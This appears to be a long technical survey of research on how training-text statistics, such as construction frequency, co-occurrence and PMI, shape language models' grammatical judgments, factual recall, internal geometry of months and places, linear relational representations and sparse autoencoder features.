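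*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared 20 verbs that have a dominant competing form with 20 that don't, matched for overall frequency and four other properties. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the unusual form was 2.36 bits per word more surprising than the usual one for verbs with a dominant competitor, and 0.91 bits more surprising for the others. Each additional bit halves the probability.

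This is a weaker test of preemption than it appears. A verb counted as having a competitor if one construction made up at least 60% of its relevant uses. In the other group, no construction exceeded 45%, or there was no close equivalent. A model that had only learned how often each verb occurs in each construction would show much the same difference, because the usual form is more dominant for verbs with a competitor.

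Guo and colleagues' intervention is more useful here. They trained models further on text in which they had altered the frequency of the competing form, repeated the training with five random seeds, and added a control that changed the frequencies in the opposite direction. They report that the models' preferences shifted as preemption predicts. Because the models had already been pretrained, this shows that competing forms can change an existing preference, but not that the preference originally arose in the same way. Testing that would require changing the pretraining text.

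### Learning a construction from its relatives

A more drastic test than deleting most of a verb's passives is to remove an entire construction and see whether a model can still judge it from indirect evidence in related sentences. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) did this in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, applying fifteen filters to a corpus of Wikipedia text. One filter removed every sentence whose subject noun came with a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear." A model could still learn that "doesn't" agrees with "sketch" if it combined evidence from ordinary agreement with evidence from phrases like "a sketch of lights" used as objects.

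The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one token at a time and carries forward a summary. Each of the two types had about 67 million parameters. With five runs for every filter and for the unfiltered text, this came to 160 models. They tested them on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. These are the changes in accuracy on the sentences that each filter targeted:

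| Filter | Sentences removed | LSTM (points) | Transformer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | 18.5% | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| Subjects with any noun from the agreement tests | 11.3% | −3.8 | −6.4 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | 0.09% | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| Average over all the filters' target tests | | −5.4 | −4.6 |

Memory for sentences of the same kind can't explain most of the models' accuracy, since removing those sentences from the training text usually lowered accuracy only slightly. But the average drops look larger as a share of the models' accuracy above chance. Before filtering, the transformers scored about 73% on the targeted tests, or 23 points above chance. They lost about a fifth of that margin, and the LSTMs lost about a quarter of theirs.

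Accuracy also misses some of the effect, because a sentence pair counts as correct whenever the grammatical version has the higher probability, however small the difference. Patil and colleagues found that filtering usually moved this difference towards zero. Where the unfiltered models had given the grammatical sentence a much higher probability, filtering could remove much of the difference without causing more errors. Direct examples may therefore matter more than the accuracies suggest.

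Filtering can also unintentionally change the amount of training text. The researchers cut all the corpora to the same number of lines, but some filters removed longer sentences, so the number of tokens differed by up to 4.2%. The prepositional filter caused the largest difference and also the LSTMs' largest drop. But the transformers lost 29 points after a filter that removed fewer than one sentence in a thousand, so missing text doesn't explain every drop.

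For some constructions, the indirect evidence is hard to identify. Models still judged phrases such as "at least" and "at most" under negation fairly well after the filter had removed the relevant sentences, and Patil and colleagues could not name an obvious source. Related constructions that they didn't think of may have provided the evidence. The filters also relied on an automatic grammatical parser, so they may have missed some direct examples, although the researchers deliberately made the filters broader than necessary to reduce that risk.

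To identify the source of a model's knowledge of a construction, researchers can also remove related constructions that may have contributed to it from the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) manipulated training text to study a rare combination of adjective and noun. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* cites their work as showing that a model can learn a rare phenomenon from related, less rare ones. A corpus can therefore contain evidence about a construction that never appears in it, and a correlation between the construction's count and the model's accuracy would miss that evidence.

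### Adding text to test for missing data

When a model fails on a construction, the training text may contain too few examples, or the model may be unable to learn it. Adding examples to the text can distinguish these explanations, while removing text can't. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* took the nine BLiMP tests on which a small GPT-2 model did worst and trained a new model for each. The researchers replaced 1% of the 100-million-token corpus with synthetic documents that contained about 3,000 examples of the construction. For a control model, they replaced 1% of the corpus with random synthetic text.

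| Grammatical and ungrammatical version | Original text (%) | Random addition (%) | Targeted addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever…" / "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever…" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "Should I ever join?" / "I should ever join." | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
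| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" / "…healed herself" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Accuracy improved on eight of the nine tests, including the first three above, but on two of those eight it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Improvement is good evidence that this kind of model can learn at least something about the construction. A failure to improve is weaker evidence that it can't, because a larger change to the text or a larger model might have succeeded.

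Training on more ordinary text was less effective than adding the right examples. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 36.2% on the "herself who" sentences, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. The small model reached 72.3% with a dose of 0.01%, or about 30 examples.

However, a lack of examples can't fully explain the original failures. A model that knew nothing about a construction should score around 50%. A score of 20.9% means the model usually preferred the wrong sentence, so some other regularity in its training text must have led it to do so. The added examples seem to have overcome that regularity. A corpus count may therefore need to consider the number of examples relative to the strength of the misleading evidence.

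It is also unclear how general the new knowledge is. The researchers generated the added sentences from the tests' grammatical templates. To choose between "herself who Karen" and "herself who criticized", a model only has to learn that a name is more likely than a verb after "herself who". It went through its training text 20 times, so 30 examples gave it about 600 chances to learn that. Neighbouring words don't help in the same way on the "actresses" test, because the wrong noun, "Alice", is the closer one. This could explain why accuracy on that test didn't improve however many examples the researchers added, and it fits their suggestion that the distance and the distracting noun made the construction hard. Rarity alone is a poor explanation, because the filters for the "herself who" and "actresses" constructions each removed about 0.01% of sentences from Patil and colleagues' Wikipedia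 text.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. On a test of sentences that begin with "there", accuracy fell from 23.4% to 12.6% after the random addition, and to 13.2% after the smallest targeted one. On the "only" sentences, accuracy was 41.9% with a dose of 0.01% but 31.0% with a dose ten times as large. Gains of 40 points are much larger than these swings, but gains of 12 or 13 points would need repeated runs to be convincing.

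### Delay, scale and mechanism

The models retrained from scratch in these studies are tiny by current standards and learned from about 100 million words or tokens. Nadkarni and colleagues used larger models, but in their experiments on facts and exam questions they changed the text only within the first 3,150 steps of training. Earlier studies of OLMo and Pythia found a strong relation between frequency and factual accuracy much later in training. Frequency could matter more or less in that later period than in the one Nadkarni and colleagues tested.

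Stopping at the next checkpoint also leaves unclear whether the changed text prevented the model from learning a fact or only delayed it. A model that misses the documents about one fact may learn it a few hundred steps later from other documents. Lesci and colleagues found that much of the immediate effect of training on a passage fades, and the effect of removing one may fade too. A researcher could test this by continuing to train the changed-text model on the original text and measuring how long the difference in accuracy lasts. If the difference soon disappeared, co-occurrence would explain when the model learned the fact but not why the finished model knows it.

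Several mechanisms could explain even a lasting effect. A model that no longer answers "Paris" may have lost a general association between Paris and France, or a link that it uses only for questions about capitals, and its accuracy on that one question would be the same in both cases. Asking which river runs through the French capital, or which French city is not the capital, would give some indication, but a direct test has to examine the model's representations of the names.

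## Deriving a model's internal geometry from word co-occurrence

When researchers examine a language model's representations of names, they often find recognisable shapes. The vectors for the twelve months, plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, form a circle in calendar order. The vectors for place names contain enough information about location to draw a rough map. Nobody explicitly taught the models these layouts. The shapes may reflect a representation of the world that the model built from its training text, the tendency of certain words to appear near each other, or both.

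Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, contrasted two accounts of what language models learn, "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world, and argued for the second. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama 2 models and fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in the model's vector for each name. On places left out of the fitting, the probe's predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in the true coordinates (an R² of 0.88) with the smallest model and 91% with the largest. The range was 79% to 84% for the years in which historical figures died, and only 22% to 36% for places within New York City.

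A probe can predict coordinates even if the model has no map, because if the vectors only encode which country a place is in, the fitted weights can supply each country's coordinates. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had no examples from the country. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the models encode location itself, and add that groupings larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

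A more direct test of whether word statistics are enough is to work out what shape they would produce on their own and compare it with the vectors.

### How word2vec turns counts into vectors

The relevant statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association that did poorly as an explanation of adjective order. Its formula is

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of x and y. The denominator is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs of nearby words, of which 1,000 contain "ski" and 2,000 contain "December". We would expect the two words to form 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs by chance. If they form 8, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A PMI of zero means they co-occur as often as they would by chance.

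Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a single fixed vector for each word, called a word embedding, without ever computing PMI. In its most popular version, it learns to estimate the probability that a given pair of words came from the corpus. For every real pair, the program creates k false ones by combining one of its words with randomly drawn words. Its estimate depends only on the dot product of the two words' vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A larger dot product gives a higher probability.

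Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this game. With k = 5, the program sees "ski" with "December" 8 times as a real pair and, on average, 5 × 2 = 10 times as a false one. The best estimate is therefore 8/18. The program converts dot products into probabilities in such a way that the dot product equals the logarithm of the odds, here log(8/10) = −0.22. This is the same as 1.39 − log 5, and the general result is

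dot product = PMI − log k

Word2vec searches for vectors whose dot products reproduce a table, or matrix, of the PMI of every pair of words, shifted by a constant. This is called factorising the matrix. Levy and Goldberg call the factorisation implicit because the program never builds the table.

The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently, and in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors for 189,533 words, using one false pair for each real one. The vectors' score was 31% short of the best possible with 100 dimensions and 7% short with 1,000. Training gives more weight to frequent pairs, so shorter vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table and lose much of the detail.

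### Four seasons on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this connection to predict the shapes. They measure association with a close relative of PMI:

association = (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / (½ × (P(x, y) + P(x)P(y)))

For "ski" and "December" this gives (8 − 2)/5 = 1.2, compared with a PMI of 1.39. Its advantage is that it always lies between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of two words that never co-occur is minus infinity.

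Their main assumption is that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. March and May should then have the same association as September and November. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change their association. They also assume that the association between two years, or between two places, depends only on the distance between them.

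A small invented example shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.3 with its neighbours and −0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Summer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Autumn | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Winter | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

To find the vectors, we look for the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each season, that keeps its shape when we multiply it by the table. The multiplication only scales the pattern by a factor, its eigenvalue. For example, take the pattern with 1 for spring, −1 for autumn and 0 for the others. The spring row gives 1 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2, the autumn row gives −1.2 and the other two rows give 0. The result is the same pattern multiplied by 1.2. The table has four such patterns:

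| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Spring against autumn | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Summer against winter | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the seasons' vectors, and a larger eigenvalue spreads the seasons further apart along that coordinate. The first pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate. Researchers usually centre the vectors (subtract their average) before plotting them, which removes this pattern. The next two patterns have equal eigenvalues, so they spread the seasons equally in two directions. After scaling, spring is at (0.77, 0), summer at (0, 0.77), autumn at (−0.77, 0) and winter at (0, −0.77), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last pattern moves spring and autumn up by 0.22 and summer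 and winter down by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Karkada and colleagues find this shape in the months too.

The vectors reflect the order of the seasons because the association between two seasons falls with their distance in the yearly cycle. If every season had an association of 0.3 with every other, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.7. The seasons would then be at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart, and the vectors would contain no information about which season follows which.

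With twelve months there are more patterns, but all of them are waves. The first pair rises and falls once a year, the next pair twice, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that association falls roughly exponentially with distance, and for a large number of evenly spaced words this gives the size of each wave:

size of wave n ∝ 1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

Here σ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first, and the third is about one-third the size of the first. A plot of the two largest directions therefore shows a smooth circle, and adding more directions reveals the faster waves as ripples. Years don't wrap around as months do, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles, and they form an open curve instead of a circle.

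### Testing the waves

The co-occurrence counts came from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and covered the 25,000 most common words. The association between months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and the exponential curve fitted well except for the association of a month with itself.

Because the coordinates are waves, the theory predicts that any two plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the kind of looping figure that an oscilloscope draws from two signals of different frequencies. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, and so do the vectors for the 365 calendar dates when the researchers treat a date such as "January 1" as one word. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the association between those years no longer depends only on how far apart they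 are.

A further prediction explains why a linear probe can read off a year. A year is a straight line in time, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, more closely as we add faster waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the squared error falls at least as fast as

squared error ∝ r^(−1/D)

where r is the number of coordinates that the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions of the thing it predicts. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many coordinates for time but four times as many for places, which have two dimensions. The researchers tested this for time with the vectors for 1900 to 2020, fitting a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on 60 others. The error on the years used for fitting fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the others rose sharply when the number of coordinates approached 60, since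 the probe could then fit its own 60 years perfectly. A standard penalty on large weights removed that problem.

They then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The months form a circle and the years an open curve, as in the word embeddings. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts patterns that change slowly across the map, for instance from one coast to the other. The researchers report that word embeddings, Gemma 2 and a smaller model that produces vectors for whole texts all match these patterns well.

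This comparison leaves much less room for fitting after the fact than choosing an n-gram rule for every token, because the curves for months and years have only a few adjustable numbers, which the researchers estimated from the counts. The comparison for the states is looser. The researchers chose two numbers by eye, though they say the patterns hardly depend on them, and they left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes better than their absolute sizes, mainly because the real table has many negative eigenvalues, while the simple version of the theory assumes it has none.

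### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The simplest explanation for the circle in word embeddings is that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrences of the months with each other, as in the example of the seasons. The circle could also come from the months' co-occurrences with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Months that are close in the year share many such neighbours, so their vectors could be similar even if no two months ever appeared together. If the months never co-occurred more often than chance, the circle would disappear under the first explanation but remain under the second.

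Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the association between every pair of months to zero in the 25,000-word table. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the table. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the original associations. The plot leaves out "May" because the word's other meaning distorts its vector.

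The abstract describes the deletion as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited only the table. Removing the sentences would be a more drastic test because it would also remove co-occurrences between the months and other words. For example, "The ski season runs from December to March" connects both months with "ski", and the edited table keeps those connections.

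The result supports the explanation that the circle comes from indirect evidence spread over many words, and refutes the explanation that it depends on direct co-occurrence between months. The months' co-occurrences may still contribute in the unedited table, but they aren't necessary. The refuted explanation would have passed an ordinary observational test, because these co-occurrences match the circle almost perfectly. Time of year is a confounder, since it affects both how often two months appear together and which other words appear near each of them.

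To explain why the circle is so robust, the researchers treat the time of year as a hidden variable. Each seasonal word has a peak season, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

P(word i at time t) = P(word i) × [1 + g(t − peak of i)]

The function g is positive near the peak and negative far from it. If all seasonal words have the same g and their peaks are spread evenly over the year, the association between any two of them depends only on the distance between their peaks. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the model rather than an assumption. Real words fit this only roughly, since "Christmas" has a much narrower season than "beach".

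The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the deletion changes the same few entries however large the vocabulary is. In the experiment, it changed 144 of 625 million entries. With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep the strongest patterns in the table, including the seasonal wave across thousands of words. With 25,000 dimensions, they could also have reproduced the zeros.

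Karkada and colleagues also tried much smaller tables, containing only the months and some helper words, again with no association between the months. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. This supports the explanation, but the researchers had chosen the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors were related to those of the months, so we would expect them to work well. Randomly chosen words are a fairer test, and adding more of them also improved the reconstruction, though more slowly than adding seasonal words did.

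### Analogies without the pairs

An earlier experiment gave a similar result after deleting actual sentences. Word embeddings can be used to complete analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?" by subtracting the vector for "Paris" from the vector for "France", adding the vector for "Berlin" and finding the nearest word. One possible explanation is that the corpus contains many sentences that mention a capital together with its country.

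Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, removed such sentences from a web corpus of 3 billion tokens and trained new embeddings. In the strictest version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the test set for a relation, such as any two names from the list of capitals and countries. They replaced each removed sentence with two others, each containing one of the words, which kept the words about as frequent as before.

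| Relation | Original corpus (%) | Strictest replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 33.6 |
| Family words, such as "king" and "queen" | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| US cities and their states | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Nationalities, such as "Greece" and "Greek" | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Average of six relations | 51.9 | 42.7 |

Most of the ability survived, so sentences that contain both words can't be its main source. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings learn features of each word separately. "Madrid" would still appear near words for government buildings and Spanish culture, for example, even if it never appeared near "Spain". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers a theory of why analogies survive such deletions. This theory is much like the one for months, but its hidden variables are attributes with two values, such as male and female, instead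 of a continuous time of year.

But the direct sentences matter more for capitals than for nationalities. Removing them cut accuracy on the capitals of the world by about a third. After a milder deletion, the analogy that should have led to "Madrid" ranked "Barcelona" and "Valencia" as the top two answers and "Madrid" fifth. The indirect evidence was enough to find a large Spanish city but not to identify the capital. Learning a general position, such as a season or a region, may take fewer direct statements than learning a particular fact.

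### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues' proofs and deletion test apply only to word embeddings, which learn only from co-occurrence. For Gemma 2, the evidence is that its vectors have the shapes the theory predicts. The co-occurrence counts came from Wikipedia, not from Gemma's training text. Other researchers have retrained language models on changed text to test factual knowledge, but Karkada and colleagues did not retrain one in this study.

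Most other explanations probably predict a similar shape, so the agreement is not strong evidence about Gemma. A language model also learns from word order and long passages, which reflect the calendar too. Lists that run from January to December could teach it the order of the months, and so could stories that move from winter to spring. Any method that learns that nearby months are similar, and treats all parts of the year alike, should produce something close to a circle. The likelihood ratio between pairwise co-occurrence and these other sources is therefore not far from 1.

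The kinks at the world wars could provide a stronger test. The corpus breaks the symmetry there, so a model that had learned only how much time separates two years should not reproduce them. Finding the same kinks in a language model's vectors would be better evidence for the influence of word statistics than finding another smooth curve. The size of a kink should also depend on how much the model's training text covers the wars.

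Gemma's vectors also differ from word embeddings in ways that counts of word pairs can't explain. A word embedding has one vector for "May", which mixes the month with the verb. When the researchers gave Gemma the single word "May", its vector was out of place in the circle at every layer. In "The month of the year is May", the vector moved closer to its proper place from one layer to the next. Co-occurrence could have shaped the circle, but Gemma also used the rest of the sentence to distinguish the month from the verb, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how it does this.

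Other differences come from the tokenizer. Gemma splits years into digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. In a word embedding, each of these years is a separate word.

### Whether a statistical origin rules out a world model

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the strongest sceptical case. It repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with word embeddings in place of Llama 2, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. These averages accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in places' coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variation in people's years of death. Texts about places in the same region share words for language, food and weather, and texts about people of the same era share its vocabulary. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names also indicate where the place is, because they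 include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

Llama 2 did considerably better, but Barenholtz found that most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, none of the methods ordered the names well, though a real map or timeline should. Averaged word vectors also don't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz then used embeddings that do, with one vector for each Wikipedia article. These matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on years of death and a Pythia model on coordinates.

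He concludes that successful decoding can't by itself show that a model represents a property beyond its word associations. This also applies to similar studies. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, and used it to put US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in approximate order. They take their results as further evidence for representations that reflect the real world. For news articles, they checked that an axis made from randomly chosen dates doesn't work, which guards against a chance result. But speeches and articles from the same years mention the same people and wars, so we would expect some order from vocabulary alone.

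The opposite answer accepts the statistics but denies that they are evidence against a world model. December and January appear together because they are close in time and share weather and holidays. The table of associations gets its symmetry from the year, and compressing the table recovers the calendar. A map drawn entirely from travellers' reports would still be a map. On this view, Gurnee and Tegmark originally posed a false choice between statistics and a world model. Karkada and colleagues seem to lean this way, saying that models develop "a form of perceptual grounding", for example when they arrange colours in a wheel after training only on text.

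This answer is persuasive about where the shapes come from, but it sets a rather low standard for having a world model. By the same reasoning, the table of sixteen numbers in the four seasons example would count as a model of the year. Most people who argue about world models require more, namely that the model uses the circle or the map to work things out. Gurnee and Tegmark claim only to have found basic ingredients of a world model.

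Barenholtz's comparison doesn't address whether a language model uses the information in its vectors, as he acknowledges, because a word embedding doesn't do anything with its vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small test of whether a model does. They found a neuron, a single internal unit, in Llama 2 whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set its activity to different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. So the model uses something related to time when it answers. The test doesn't show whether the model uses a timeline or a loose association with the vocabulary of each decade, and either could have come from co-occurrence.

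Cases in which text and the world disagree could help separate these possibilities. London and New York are 5,500 kilometres apart, but they probably appear together in text far more often than they would if only distance mattered. A language model that has only word associations should therefore place them too close together and underestimate the distance or flight time between them. If the model's vectors put the cities at the right distance despite the co-occurrence counts, and changing those vectors also changed its answers about distance, that would be good evidence that the model uses a map, even if it learned the map entirely from text.

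## Using counts and text examples to interpret model components

Researchers also use corpora to interpret parts of a model much smaller than a map or a circle of months. Some compare how often a concept occurs in the training text with how the model encodes it. Others run a large body of text through the model and label a single internal unit based on the passages that activate it most.

### Facts that a linear formula can decode

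A language model goes through many non-linear steps between reading "Miles Davis plays the" and predicting "trumpet". For some relations, though, one linear formula gives nearly the same result for almost every subject:

final vector ≈ β × W × subject vector + b

The subject vector is the model's representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. W is a table of weights and b is a vector, and both are the same for every musician. Researchers call this formula a linear relational embedding.

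In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula for each relation from eight examples. For each example, they measured how much every number in the final vector changes when a number in the subject vector changes slightly, and they averaged the results to get W. The factor β strengthens the part of the formula that depends on the subject, because without it the formula tends to give much the same answer for every subject.

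They scored each relation by what they call causality, which is the proportion of edits to the model's representations that switch its prediction. For example, they edited the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens, and calculated the edit by inverting the linear formula. The score therefore measures whether the representation affects the answer, not whether anything in the training text caused the representation.

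A simpler score, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the formula and the model predict the same token. Merullo and colleagues trusted it less, because a formula can easily match a model that gives the same answer for every subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in OLMo 3, whose first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people when the question was which university they attended.

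### Co-occurrence and linear representations

Merullo and colleagues compared the causality scores of 24 factual relations with counts from the training text. For two OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence up to each of eight checkpoints. For GPT-J, they had only counts from whole documents in the Pile.

| Average count for the relation | Correlation with causality |
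|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 |
| Subject | 0.66 |
| Object | 0.59 |

A relation's average causality exceeded 0.9 when its number of co-occurrences was above a threshold of about 1,000 for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J with 6 billion, and 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this. Relations above the threshold scored highly even at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens.

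A model can answer correctly without a linear representation. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. Across eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42. This may be partly because co-occurrence is a worse measure for these relations, since a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

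Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions because retraining the models on changed text would have cost too much. Relations with different counts also differ in fame and variety of phrasing, as in other studies of frequency. Following one relation through training doesn't solve this, because its count rises at every checkpoint along with everything else the model learns. The high scores at the first checkpoint show that long training isn't necessary, but the relations that had passed the threshold by then were the best-covered ones, which had their other advantages from the start.

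Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining method would be a direct test if a researcher measured causality as well as accuracy on the retrained models. If removing co-occurrences lowered accuracy but left the relation as linear as before, the count would affect whether the model learns the facts, not how it encodes them.

### What the subject brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends on what the model already associates with the subject before the prompt specifies a relation. They gave OLMo 3 neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and used the subject's internal vector to estimate which tokens the model was likely to produce. The estimate relied on a linear approximation that contained no information about the relation. If "Paris" ranks near the top of the estimated tokens, the capital should be easy to decode.

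Across 28 relations, the typical rank of the model's answer in this list had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capitals. The association was weaker at the extremes. A formula for the gender of a name did better than expected from the list, presumably because there are only two possible answers. Formulas for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers, did worse than expected.

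The answer's overall frequency, which Rohweder and colleagues estimated from the model's own probabilities after ten generic openings, hardly mattered (the correlation was −0.11). This doesn't contradict Merullo and colleagues' result, because overall frequency is different from how often the answer appears with the subject. Co-occurrence could still be the cause. Text that often mentions Paris with France may put "Paris" near the top of the list, which may in turn make the capital easy to decode. Adjusting for position in the list would then remove part of the effect that a researcher wanted to measure. A better comparison would use relations with similar co-occurrence counts but different positions in the list. If linearity still varied with position, the count would only be a proxy for how prominently the text connects the two names.

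Linearity also seems to matter for what a model learns later. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) created new relations by randomly relabelling the answers of existing ones, then trained eleven models further on some of the subjects. The more linear the original relation was, the better a model extended the new one to other subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. How often the subjects appeared in pretraining text did not explain this. Co-occurrence still could, since a subject can be common without often appearing near the relevant answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which links linearity to made-up answers, lists the frequency of each relation in pretraining as an unobserved confounder.

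### Estimating training counts from the model

If linearity rises with frequency, researchers might be able to estimate how often a name occurred in unreleased training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to do this from the linearity scores and the language model's confidence in the right answer. They fitted the regression on one language model and tested it on another, and every test used relations left out of the fitting. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

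| Information used | Object count, GPT-J (%) | Object count, OLMo (%) | Co-occurrence, GPT-J (%) | Co-occurrence, OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity scores | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Confidence and accuracy only | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| The average count every time | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The figures are uncertain by 7 to 17 points, so only the first column shows a clear success. Co-occurrence counts are so similar that guessing the average works almost as well as anything else. The regression does worst on the statistic that had the strongest correlation with causality. These results are compatible because the correlation compares averages for whole relations, while the regression estimates the count for each pair of names.

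The regression's individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression estimated 5,826 occurrences when the question was who Prince William's mother is, and 131 when the question was who Prince Harry's mother is. Its estimate for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high.

These predictions can't make up for the lack of a causal test, although Merullo and colleagues offer them partly for that purpose. The regression would work just as well if some other property of well-known names made their relations linear.

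### Concept frequency and sparse autoencoders

Linear relational embeddings require a list of relations chosen in advance. Researchers can look for concepts without such a list by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each internal vector of a language model as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large set. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

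To find out which concepts get a feature, they took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they looked at the five features that it activated most and judged whether any was specifically about that concept. Elements that are common in text nearly always had a feature, while rare ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature at a frequency slightly below

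1 / number of active features

The largest SAE had about 12 million active features, and its threshold was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion active features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The counts were rough because a search for "lead", for example, finds the verb as well as the metal.

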